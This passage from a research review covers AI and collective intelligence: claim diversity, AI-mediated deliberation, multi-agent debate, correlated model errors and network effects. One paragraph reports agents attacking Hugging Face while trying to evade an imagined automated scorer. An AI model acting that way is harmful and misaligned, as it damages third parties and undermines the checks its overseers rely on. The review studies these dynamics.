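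For a group that wants to know things, the variety of claims matters more than the variety of style. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each. They split the answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped those with the same meaning. They then calculated the diversity of the claims on each topic:

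diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims that fall into group i. The result is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. A model that makes four different claims about a topic equally often has a diversity of 4, but if it makes one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, its diversity drops to about 2.6.

Every model's output was less varied than the top 40 pages from a Google search on the same topic. The most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, compared with at least 3,110 for the search results. For five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues checked, the models' claims about the country matched English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language.

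This comparison somewhat favors search. Few people read forty pages, and if everyone reads the first two, Google is a hub as well. The measure also counts false claims as diversity. A model that invents a new date for a battle each time it is asked will score as more diverse than one that always gives the right date. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by defining variety as the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning. In the two subject areas they tested, leading models often gave the same few standard answers when many others would have been valid.

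| Study | Wording | Ideas or claims | Shared factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | Not separately | Meaning of people's stories | Not measured |
| De Rooij and Biskjaer | No | Meaning of people's creative work | Not measured |
| Wenger and Kenett | Words in common | Meaning of models' answers | Not measured |
| Sourati and colleagues | Writing complexity | Only to check that polishing kept the meaning | Not measured |
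| Wright and colleagues | No | Factual claims, true or false | Not measured |
| Kirsten and colleagues | No | Valid answers and reasoning | Not measured |

The last column matters most for the comparison with hubs in estimation. There is good evidence that a shared AI makes people's ideas somewhat more alike, and that models draw on a narrower range of claims than the web. These studies don't show that people who share an AI make the same factual mistakes, or that their majority is wrong more often. To find out, researchers could ask people factual questions, let some consult one model while others consult several or none, and measure how strongly their errors correlate. They would also need to check whether the models make the same mistakes, because if they do, comparing one model with several wouldn't be a real test.

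### Can variety come back?

There seems to be no direct test of whether people react to growing sameness by trying to sound different. Some expect them to, and expect the problem to correct itself as a result. This is plausible, because a writer gains by sounding different once everyone's advertisements and stories sound alike. The limited indirect evidence is mildly against it. The variance of Reddit writers' style was still declining two years after ChatGPT's release, though they were free to write differently. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI. Neither result rules out a slower reaction, especially once readers or customers start paying for something unusual.

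Users can also ask for variety. Wenger and Kenett tried this with the test that asks for unusual uses of an object.

| Instruction to the models | Average difference between two models' answers |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.46 |
| Be imaginative | 0.50 |
| Be as original and bold as possible, for a promised $200 | 0.58 |
| Be unoriginal and bland | 0.49 |
| (People, for comparison) | 0.74 |

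The most demanding instruction closed about 42% of the gap between models and people. Even asking for bland answers made the models slightly less alike, perhaps because each model's version of bland was different. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories were almost as similar when writers could get five ideas as when they could get one.

Changes to the models themselves look more promising. Wright and colleagues found that newer models made more varied claims than older ones in three of the four families they tested, with especially large gains for GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Letting a model read web pages before answering added about 656 to a typical variety score of 940. But that added variety comes from the pages, and Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit could disappear if AI writes more and more of the web. Choosing a bigger model doesn't help, since large models made less varied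 claims than small ones.

### One statement for five opinions

In the second kind of AI use, the AI conveys people's existing opinions to others. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

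Participants usually worked in groups of five. Each privately wrote a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The machine counted these predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the leading statements. Participants ranked those, privately criticised the winner, and then ranked a new set of statements that took their criticisms into account.

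This is much closer to a star network than a shared chatbot is. Everything passes through the machine, and in the standard procedure participants never read one another's words. But unlike the hubs in Becker and colleagues' experiment, the machine is not supposed to contribute a starting opinion of its own.

Participants preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time to those of human mediators, who were other participants with some training and the chance to earn a bonus. Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points. In the first set of groups, the share that unanimously took one side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

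By comparison, agreement didn't change in groups who read and rated one another's opinions directly, without a summary. People in Jayles and colleagues' experiment likewise followed an average more than a list. A joint statement may persuade people partly by hiding how much they disagreed. This may not require an AI, since an exploratory analysis found that groups also converged when they preferred the human mediator's statement.

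Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. We would expect such shifts if a shared model acted as a hub and leaned one way. But the same arguments may also have persuaded people in each group independently, which is how Tessler and colleagues interpret the result.

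The researchers checked for bias by testing whether groups moved further towards one side when more of the machine's statements leaned that way. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This is somewhat reassuring, but the check would miss a machine that wrote balanced statements while choosing better arguments for one side. Running the same questions with human mediators would be a stronger test.

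### Whether minority views survive the summary

In these small groups, minority opinions had at least as much weight as their share of participants. When groups disagreed, people on the less popular side made up 29% of participants on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the round of criticism. The minority was less successful at changing minds. It grew in 20–26% of discussions, while the majority grew in 29–32%.

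Larger groups are harder to summarise fairly. The opinions in Tessler and colleagues' experiments averaged 65 words, and the machine's statements in the comparison with human mediators averaged 126. If three hundred people each wrote 65 words, their opinions would total 19,500 words, and a 126-word statement would be less than 1% as long. It could easily omit a view held by six of those people, whereas a view held by two people in a group of five would be harder to leave out.

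*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries systematically under-represented minority positions, and the order in which the models received the opinions also affected the results.

The researchers trained a small model to score the 18 models' summaries, using ratings from 4,500 people who each wrote down their own opinion and then rated a summary of other people's opinions. The small model's scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48, though the figure for the best general-purpose model was about 0.20. That is good enough to detect a consistent pattern, but measuring precisely how much any one model leaves out would require more human ratings.

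The two results are consistent if the round of criticism protects minorities, since people in the Habermas Machine groups could object when a statement left them out. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes from critics of the machine that endorsement is not enough and that participants must be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. But objecting takes time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, while participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

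Some views may also be lost before or during deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was involved, especially if they were sceptical of AI. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that the model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English. Even a fair count of the predicted votes would then treat them unfairly.

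### Agreement and accuracy

The Habermas Machine experiments measured agreement, endorsement and the quality of the statements, but not whether groups became more accurate. Most of their questions had no correct answer. The machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

Two later experiments used "hidden profile" tasks, which have a right answer. The facts that reveal the best option are scattered among the group's members, so nobody can identify it alone. In both experiments, the AI had no information about the options and could only help people talk.

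Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. In some groups, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds, encouraging everyone to contribute and keeping track of pros and cons. People in these groups shared more information, mainly because the least active members contributed more. But neither the AI nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final decision.

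Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a better result with 138 groups of three who had to choose the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 decided after each new message whether to step in. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. The share of groups that chose the best candidate was 32.6% without GPT-5 and 56.5% with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

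This is encouraging, but the measure combines accuracy with agreement, because a group succeeded only if all three members chose the right candidate. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in groups with AI, so some of the improvement may have come from persuading a third member to join two who were already right. The private version of the AI gives another reason to suspect this, because it improved success just as much without significantly increasing the number of privately held facts that people shared about the best candidate (1.9 on average, compared with 1.7 without AI and 2.3 with the AI that addressed the whole group). Counting the individual votes, and the groups that agreed on a wrong candidate, would show how much of the gain was accuracy.

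The starting positions probably help explain why the two experiments had different results. In the hiring task, each member's information favored a different candidate, so groups began divided and had a reason to compare what they knew. In the city task, everyone's information favored the same wrong city. To get the right answer, those groups had to abandon a conclusion that all their members had reached separately, which many of the fully linked groups in the murder mystery also failed to do. The newer model, the smaller groups and the AI's habit of arguing for alternatives may have mattered too. An experiment that gave the same AI both tasks could separate these explanations.

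## AI agents that read one another's work

AI agents can work as a team and read one another's answers. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps. In a common arrangement called multi-agent debate, five agents get the same question and each answers alone. Each then reads the others' answers and reasons, and answers again. After one or more rounds, a program picks the most common answer.

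Teams of AI agents make it easy to study how the amount of communication affects a group. Researchers can count the agents' votes before they read one another's work and again at the end, so any difference comes from what happened in between. They can also control who reads whom, how often, and whether a message contains only a verdict or a whole solution.

### The same mistakes before the first message

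Debate can only use the variety a team starts with, and AI teams often have little. Five copies of one model differ only because each picks its words partly at random, so when one copy gets a question wrong, the others tend to make the same mistake. Even a correlation of 0.3 between their errors makes eight attempts worth only 2.6 independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this in competition mathematics by giving copies different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. It didn't work, and using a more capable model mattered far more.

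Mixing models from different companies, which looks like a better remedy, may have limited benefit. Different companies' models gave similar answers in the creativity tests of the last section, and more recent studies have found that they also make similar mistakes.

On a multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, though with 15 models some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

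*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. At that correlation, three forecasters are about as useful as 1.2 independent ones. The correlation between people's errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same questions, because surprising events can make every forecaster wrong at once.

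The most extreme result comes from stock trading, where *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.96, making the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right 64.9% of the time.

A team of stronger AI models will make fewer mistakes, but its members may be less able to catch the ones that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened more often when the models came from the same developer or shared a base architecture, and also when both were more accurate. Part of the reason may be that some wrong answers are nearly right, so accurate models are more likely to choose them.

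### Voting with and without debate

Even if agents share many of their mistakes, they might still reach the right answer by arguing. Choi, Zhu and Li tested this in *Debate or Vote* (2025) with teams of five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. The table shows average accuracy. Every team ended with a vote except those in the last row, where a central agent combined the others' answers in each round.

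| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents vote without reading anything | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| One agent combines the answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting alone did best, and more debate made the teams worse. For Qwen, though, most of the gap comes from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. The two methods tied at about 73% on the other six sets. For Llama, voting still led by 2.5 percentage points when arithmetic was excluded.

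Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent treats the answers it reads as votes. Suppose each of five agents leans towards the right answer as if it had already seen three votes for it and two against. It then answers correctly 60% of the time. After the first round, each agent adds the five new answers, including its own, to its count:

chance of being right = (3 + right answers in round 1) / (5 + 5)

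| Right answers in round 1 | Chance of this happening | Each agent's chance of being right in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% |

The last column averages exactly 60% when each row is weighted by its likelihood. A lucky first round raises everyone's chance of being right and an unlucky one lowers it, but on average reading doesn't change that chance. Choi and colleagues prove that this holds in every round, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

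Reading one another's work can even make the agents' majority vote slightly less accurate. The majority of the five is right 68.3% of the time before reading and 66.7% after one round of it, because all five agents now depend on the same first-round answers and tend to be right or wrong together.

The proof assumes that each agent reads agents that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, and that agents count answers without judging the reasons behind them. If agents could spot faulty steps in an argument, right answers would persuade more often than wrong ones and debate would help. People in Becker and colleagues' estimation experiment had a similar advantage, because those who were nearly right changed their guesses less.

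The agents mostly behaved as the model predicts, with their average individual accuracy staying roughly level from round to round. To see what debate could achieve if right answers did have an advantage, Choi and colleagues stopped agents from changing an answer once it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen teams averaged 83%. This method requires already knowing the answers, so the researchers also tried letting agents keep an answer that matched the majority, or sometimes adopt the majority's answer. Both rules improved on ordinary debate, but neither beat a plain vote on average.

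A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave much the same result on school mathematics, scoring 94.3% with voting and 94.0% with two rounds of debate. Debate did better than voting on medical questions, by 84.2% to 82.4%, when the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist.

### When criticism helps and when it hurts

Voting works for questions with a few possible answers, but it is less useful for designing a delivery route or a molecule, where every agent may propose something different. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) gave teams 11 problems of this kind, such as fitting circles into a square or finding a short route through 100 cities. A program scored every solution. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

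The best-known number from this work is that the first exchange made solutions worse 57% of the time. The conference abstract of *The Interaction Tax* applies it to "open-ended tasks" and explains it by agents converging on one answer. In the full paper, the figure comes from only two mathematical problems, where solutions got worse in 17 of 30 runs. In each run, one copy of Gemini proposed a solution, another criticised it and a third revised it. Only one model was used, so convergence between different models can't explain the result. Vague criticism is a likelier cause, as Ann and colleagues also suggest.

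Criticism did much better when a solution had to obey a clear rule. One task was to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Another was to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to 100 with no three evenly spaced, as 10, 20 and 30 are. When Gemini took the best of eight independent attempts, it never produced a valid solution to either task. With criticism, 47% of its solutions to the packing task and 73% to the number task were valid. The first exchange never made these solutions worse, but nearly all of Gemini's single attempts already broke the rule, so there were few valid solutions to damage.

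"Interaction tax" refers to what happened in teams of different models. The table shows how much a team's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when its models interacted instead of working independently.

| How the agents worked | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Each revised the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One proposed, one criticised, one revised | +0.044 | −0.035 |
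| Two exchanged criticism, then one merged their work | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Three worked apart, then one merged their work | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Teams of different models could lose more by reading one another's work, because the models were good at different problems. Claude was best at packing circles, for instance, and Gemini at a problem about sets of numbers. If the agents in a mixed team work independently, the team can keep whichever solution scores highest. If they revise one another's solutions, they may drop a good one before it has been developed.

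However, much of the evidence comes from a single problem, on which GPT-4o gave the same trivial answer every time and that answer scored well. Without this problem, the values in the second row of the table are roughly zero for both kinds of team. In a separate test on three problems, removing it also reduces the advantage of mixing models from 0.188 to a negligible 0.014.

The evidence that reading one another's work makes agents' solutions more alike is also weak. Ann and colleagues measured the average distance between solutions, which was 0.315 when different models worked apart and 0.312 when they debated. It fell to 0.229 only when an agent merged the proposals. On five of seven problems, the merging agent copied the best proposal at least 80% of the time instead of combining parts of several, which the best players in Bernstein and colleagues' route experiment seem to have done.

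Mixed teams also had opposite results on the two tasks with rules. In debates, they found valid solutions to the packing task in all 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for copies of one model. On the number task they found none, while copies of one model succeeded in 6 of 10. Ann and colleagues think an overweight bag is easy to notice and fix, while three evenly spaced numbers are hard to spot. This is plausible because a set of 20 numbers contains 1,140 triples. But it doesn't explain why criticism helped Gemini more on the number task than on the packing task.

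Ann and colleagues suggest that agents exchange scores, descriptions of methods or reasons for failure instead of whole solutions, though they have not yet tested this systematically. In one debate, a mixed team did well while its members exchanged only criticism, then got worse once they read complete solutions.

### Changing who reads whom

The studies described so far varied whether agents read one another's work. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) also varied the number of links between agents in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. Teams of seven agents judged whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true. Each agent gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a short justification, then read those of the agents it was linked to. A formula then calculated each agent's new verdict from its own verdict and theirs, giving more weight to confident verdicts.

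More links between agents made the teams faster and, on average, more accurate. When GPT-4o agents gave their own verdict a weight of 0.75, accuracy rose from 79% with two neighbors to 85% when every agent read all the others, and the time to agreement fell from 5.1 rounds to 3.4. A single GPT-4o agent scored 70%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 showed a similar but less regular pattern.

Dense teams also made more mistakes with high confidence. Both results can be true, because a team that agrees quickly will usually agree on the right verdict if most members start out right. When most start out wrong, the few who were right may give in, and a reader then sees seven agents confidently agreeing. Lorenz and colleagues warned of the same danger in groups of people whose estimates converge.

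The formula makes it hard to tell how the models would behave without it. Dense teams agreed sooner even when the formula gave neighbors no weight, presumably because the agents still read their neighbors' reports. Han and colleagues say only that their standard errors were below 0.09, so small differences in accuracy may be noise.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) offers a simple account of how errors spread. Suppose an error passes along each link with probability β in each round, and an agent that has it drops it with probability δ. While the error is rare, it spreads if

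β × ρ > δ

where ρ is a measure of how well the network is connected. For seven agents, ρ is 2 in a ring, about 2.4 in a star and 6 when everyone is linked to everyone. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.4, an error dies out in the ring and the star but spreads in the fully linked team. In the experiments, errors took over quickly in highly connected teams and in teams with a hub, and more slowly in decentralised ones.

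A hub's ability also matters. In Han and colleagues' experiments, when half the agents below the hub ran the other model, a GPT-4o hub got 82% of the claims right and a GPT-3.5 hub got 77%. Hubs agreed more often with copies of themselves than with the other model, which Han and colleagues call an alignment bias. But copies of one model would agree more often even if they had never read one another's work, so this isn't good evidence of bias.

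Choosing a good hub should be easier among AI agents than among people. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, people who did well on one question were hardly more likely to do well on the next, but language models that are strong at one kind of task tend to be strong at others. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*, tested 108 groups built from eight older models on mathematics, coding, games, writing and common sense. The number of links multiplied by the number of rounds barely predicted how well a group did. The best predictor was whether the most capable agents had the most links, followed by the agents' average ability. One group cost 75% more to run than another that had a weaker model in place of one of its members, yet it performed worse.

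The advantage of putting a strong model at the center may not hold when copies of one model debate, since Choi and colleagues' centralized teams did worst. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that moderately sparse links between AI agents work best.

### Specialists, generalists and coordinators

The effect of links also depends on how agents use them. Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, simulated teams of up to 16 agents working on 30 mathematical problems. These agents were simple search programs, not language models. A link let an agent interpret another agent's choices and take them into account. Generalists could interpret the choices of many other agents, and specialists those of only a few.

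On average, the properties of the network changed performance by only about 0.07 standard deviations, but their effects were much larger on particular kinds of task. Denser links raised performance by 1.60 standard deviations when agents had to coordinate their choices and by 0.87 when they had to find new solutions on a complicated landscape. Denser links lowered performance by 0.55 when agents had competing goals and had to negotiate.

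The agents here used their links to improve their own choices, so the benefit for finding new solutions fits Akçakır and colleagues' claim that dense links help agents who collaborate. Lazer and Friedman's agents found worse solutions when they had more links, but those agents copied whole solutions.

Links could still overload an agent, because each neighbor gave it more variables to consider. When agents could search widely at each step, teams with no links scored 6.7% higher than fully linked teams. When agents could make only tiny changes, fully linked teams scored 7.3% higher, because knowing more about the others helped each agent pick the right direction.

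How well teams of real language models perform similarly depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of team with single agents on six sets of practical tasks, such as financial analysis and fixing software. They used nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude families and gave the teams and single agents the same computing budget.

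| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Reasoning turns | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, results joined without comparison | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| A coordinator directs and checks the others | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| A coordinator, plus links among the others | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column is an estimate of how much extra work came from failures of coordination. It does not mean that separate agents failed 17 times as often as one agent. When Kim and colleagues compared the share of tasks that went wrong, the ratios were only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table suggest that only the separate agents failed noticeably more often than one agent.

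The poor result for separate agents also doesn't contradict the good results for voting. A program combined these agents' outputs, mistakes included, without comparing their answers or taking a vote.

Results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because one agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations. In a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Each step depended on the one before, and teams used up their budget discussing recipes that one agent could look up.

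Stronger agents gained less from working with others. Once one agent could solve about 45% of a set of tasks, adding more agents tended to lower the score. Kim and colleagues had only six sets of tasks, and of their results, this one held up best when they allowed for that. Mixing models didn't help either. In a small web-browsing test, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model.

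### With unlimited bandwidth, a team can become one agent

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a related explanation for these differences in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*. They studied teams that work like a relay, in which one agent does the first part of a job and sends a message to the next, which does the second part. A single agent doing the whole job would keep a full record of its reasoning, actions and observations, but the second agent in a relay sees only the message.

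If the message had no length limit, the first agent could send its whole record, and the second could carry on exactly as if it had done the first part itself. Yu and colleagues prove that such a team can reproduce anything a single agent does. Any advantage of splitting the work this way must therefore come from leaving information out of the message.

Leaving things out can help, because a long record full of failed searches can distract a model. It can also hurt, if the next agent needs something that is missing. Yu and colleagues write the gain from a message as

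gain = information left out − β × useful information lost

Here β is the receiving model's ability. A strong model can find useful facts in a messy record, so a short message helps it less and a missing fact hurts it more. Suppose the first agent's record contains 1,000 bits and its message leaves out 800, of which 5 would have been useful. With a β of 100, the gain is 800 − (100 × 5) = 300, but with a β of 200, the same message produces a loss of 200.

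To test this, Yu and colleagues compared relay teams with a single agent that followed the same plan but could see the whole record. The table shows the team's advantage in points on a 100-point scale, with the weakest model on the left.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and use an object in a simulated house | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Collect facts from the web | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
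| Plan a trip that makes sense | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| Choose a product in an online shop | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Plan a trip that meets strict requirements | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| Carry out office tasks with exact details | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

In the simulated house, the second agent needs only the object's location, so a short message is enough. But on a trip with a strict budget, the hotel choice depends on what the flights cost, and the strongest model did far better on that task with the full record.

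As expected, the strongest model's success rate in the simulated house fell, from 89.5% to 84.3%, when the message no longer gave the object's location and condition.

The theory explains the pattern well but doesn't predict its size. Nobody measured β directly, and Yu and colleagues used their own judgment to decide which tasks needed detailed messages. The formula measures information rather than success at the task. The comparison also slightly overstates the teams' advantage, because forcing a single agent to follow the team's plan often made it perform worse. In the simulated house, the strongest model scored 90.3% when it worked alone using its own approach, slightly more than the team. The weakest scored 36.6% alone and 54.5% in a team.

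More bandwidth hurts weak models in a relay because the full record is cluttered. The harm in Lazer and Friedman's simulation was a loss of variety, but agents in a relay have little variety to lose because they aren't looking for rival solutions. Unlimited messages in a debate could do both kinds of harm. If five copies of one model all read everything the others have read and written, they have the same information, and their next answers differ only by chance, as if one agent had answered five times.

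### Sending internal states instead of words

Text limits how much agents can tell each other. Before a language model writes each word or part of a word, it computes thousands of numbers that reflect the text so far and what might come next, but the reader sees only the word piece it picks. A choice among 100,000 word pieces carries at most 17 bits. An internal state of 4,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to 64,000 bits, several thousand times as many, though much of that may be of no use to another agent.

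Researchers have begun to connect models by passing internal states directly between them, which would give groups of agents the highest bandwidth of any considered so far. Kim and colleagues say this could avoid the cost and delay of writing everything out, and they expect it could change their results. They didn't test it, so their experiments don't show whether it would make agents' answers more accurate or more alike.

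Sharing internal states instead of text could help a group of agents or hurt it. An agent that is 51% sure of one answer and 49% sure of another may write down only the first. Its internal state could also pass on the doubt, and Jayles and colleagues found that people became more cautious when they could see how much others disagreed. But an agent that receives another's internal state gets its half-formed conclusions along with the evidence, and has less chance to reach its own. Yu and colleagues' argument suggests that a relay of strong models would gain most from sharing internal states, because those models lose most when a message leaves something out.

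Groups of agents that exchange internal states may be less varied because copies of one model are easier to connect. An internal state is a list of numbers that means different things to different models, so it needs translating before another company's model can use it. Copies don't need this translation, but they are also the agents most likely to share the same mistakes.

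## Large populations of AI agents

AI agents also work in populations much larger than the debating teams of the last section. In July 2026, a population of OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) traces the attack partly to a rumor. A few agents wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would disqualify their solutions. The belief spread through a message board, and the effort to evade this imaginary check helped motivate the attack.

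As a population of AI agents grows, the number of links between agents and the volume of messages each agent receives tend to grow too. If every agent can reach every other, 16 agents have 120 possible links and 128 agents have 8,128. If every agent also broadcasts once per round, each receives 15 messages per round in the smaller group and 127 in the larger. But a population can also grow while each agent keeps four contacts and reads one message at a time. Only the links and messages count as bandwidth, so a study that adds agents may not test the effect of bandwidth.

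### Agreeing on a word

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the number of agents in a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each pick one of two words, such as "tall" or "short". Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Agents aren't told how many others are playing, and they get no points for agreement beyond their own pair.

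The researchers used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words that often reveal social bias. To simulate thousands of agents with little computation, they recorded how likely each model was to pick each word in all 1,365 possible states of an agent's memory. Simple programs then drew words with those probabilities, and their behavior closely matched that of groups of real language models. Groups ranged from two to about 10,000 agents, and all agents in a group were based on the same model.

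Interaction sometimes enlarged a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created a new one, and sometimes reversed one. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but 60% of groups of three settled on "African", as did practically all groups of a thousand. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

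Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

### Why large groups become predictable

A simplified game shows how all this can happen. Suppose agents choose between "red" and "blue", and each has a 40% chance of starting with red. In every later round, each agent looks at two choices from the previous round, drawn at random (possibly the same one twice). If they match, it copies them. If they differ, it picks red 60% of the time. When a share x of the group has just picked red, an agent's chance of picking red next is

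x² + 0.6 × 2x(1 − x)

In a very large group, random variation averages out and the share of red follows this formula. It rises from 40% to 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, and continues until everyone says red. Although the agents initially prefer blue, the way they respond to mixed evidence leads them all to red. In a pair, by contrast, both agents start with blue 36% of the time, and in those cases they never see red.

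| Number of agents | Simplified game: groups that settle on red | GPT-4o: groups that settle on "African" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | Not reported here |
| 3 | 49% | 60% |
| 10 | 77% | 72% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 1,000 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

Flint and colleagues describe the same change. In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck soon fills most agents' memories. In a large group, no early lead is big enough to do this, so the model's typical response to its memories steers everyone to one word. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that the losing word is sometimes stable too, so a group already using it would keep it, but large groups starting from scratch never settle on it.

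Flint and colleagues caution that "bias" here is internal to the coordination game and does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values. Neither word in the game is a correct answer, so the results also can't show whether larger groups are more accurate.

### More links between the same agents

Any two agents could meet in that game, so agents in larger groups had more possible partners. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, separated the number of possible partners from group size. They reused the recorded probabilities, kept the number of agents constant within each comparison, and changed who could meet whom. They also kept the number of encounters per round the same, so extra links gave agents more partners but not more messages.

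More links led to faster agreement with three of the four models, though the benefit soon levelled off. With four partners each, QwQ agents took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree as they did when any two agents could interact. With 16 partners, they took at most 1.8 times as long. Llama agents showed no consistent pattern.

How the agents were linked rarely changed which word won. The same word won most runs in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always led to agreement. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he". When 10,000 agents could all meet one another, they always settled on "she", but when each had four partners, they settled on "he" in 95% of runs.

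Having fewer links could even make agreement possible. Large populations of Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old" when any agent could meet any other, but always did when each had four permanent partners. They failed to agree when the researchers kept reshuffling the partners, so agents apparently needed to keep the same few partners.

Hubs had as much influence here as in the estimation experiments with people. Passaro and colleagues added stubborn agents that always used the losing word, and measured how many were needed to overturn an established one. In a network with strong hubs, it typically took 3% of the population if the stubborn agents were the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest links.

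The arrangement of links between agents made little difference in a task where some answers were better than others. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, had 16 AI agents search a map on the same eight networks that Mason and Watts used with people. By default, the agents started at the exact center of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, and the network had no significant effect, because agents that all start in the same place have nothing different to tell one another. When the agents were told to start at random, shorter paths between them helped, but by less than 3 points out of 100 across all eight networks. The instruction itself raised the average score by 9.4 points.

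### Longer messages

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, varied group size and message length separately. In this version of the naming game, a speaker sends m words, drawn from its current beliefs, and the listener moves part of the way towards them. If agents slightly favor one of two words, the chance that the group settles on it is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−mNh/α))

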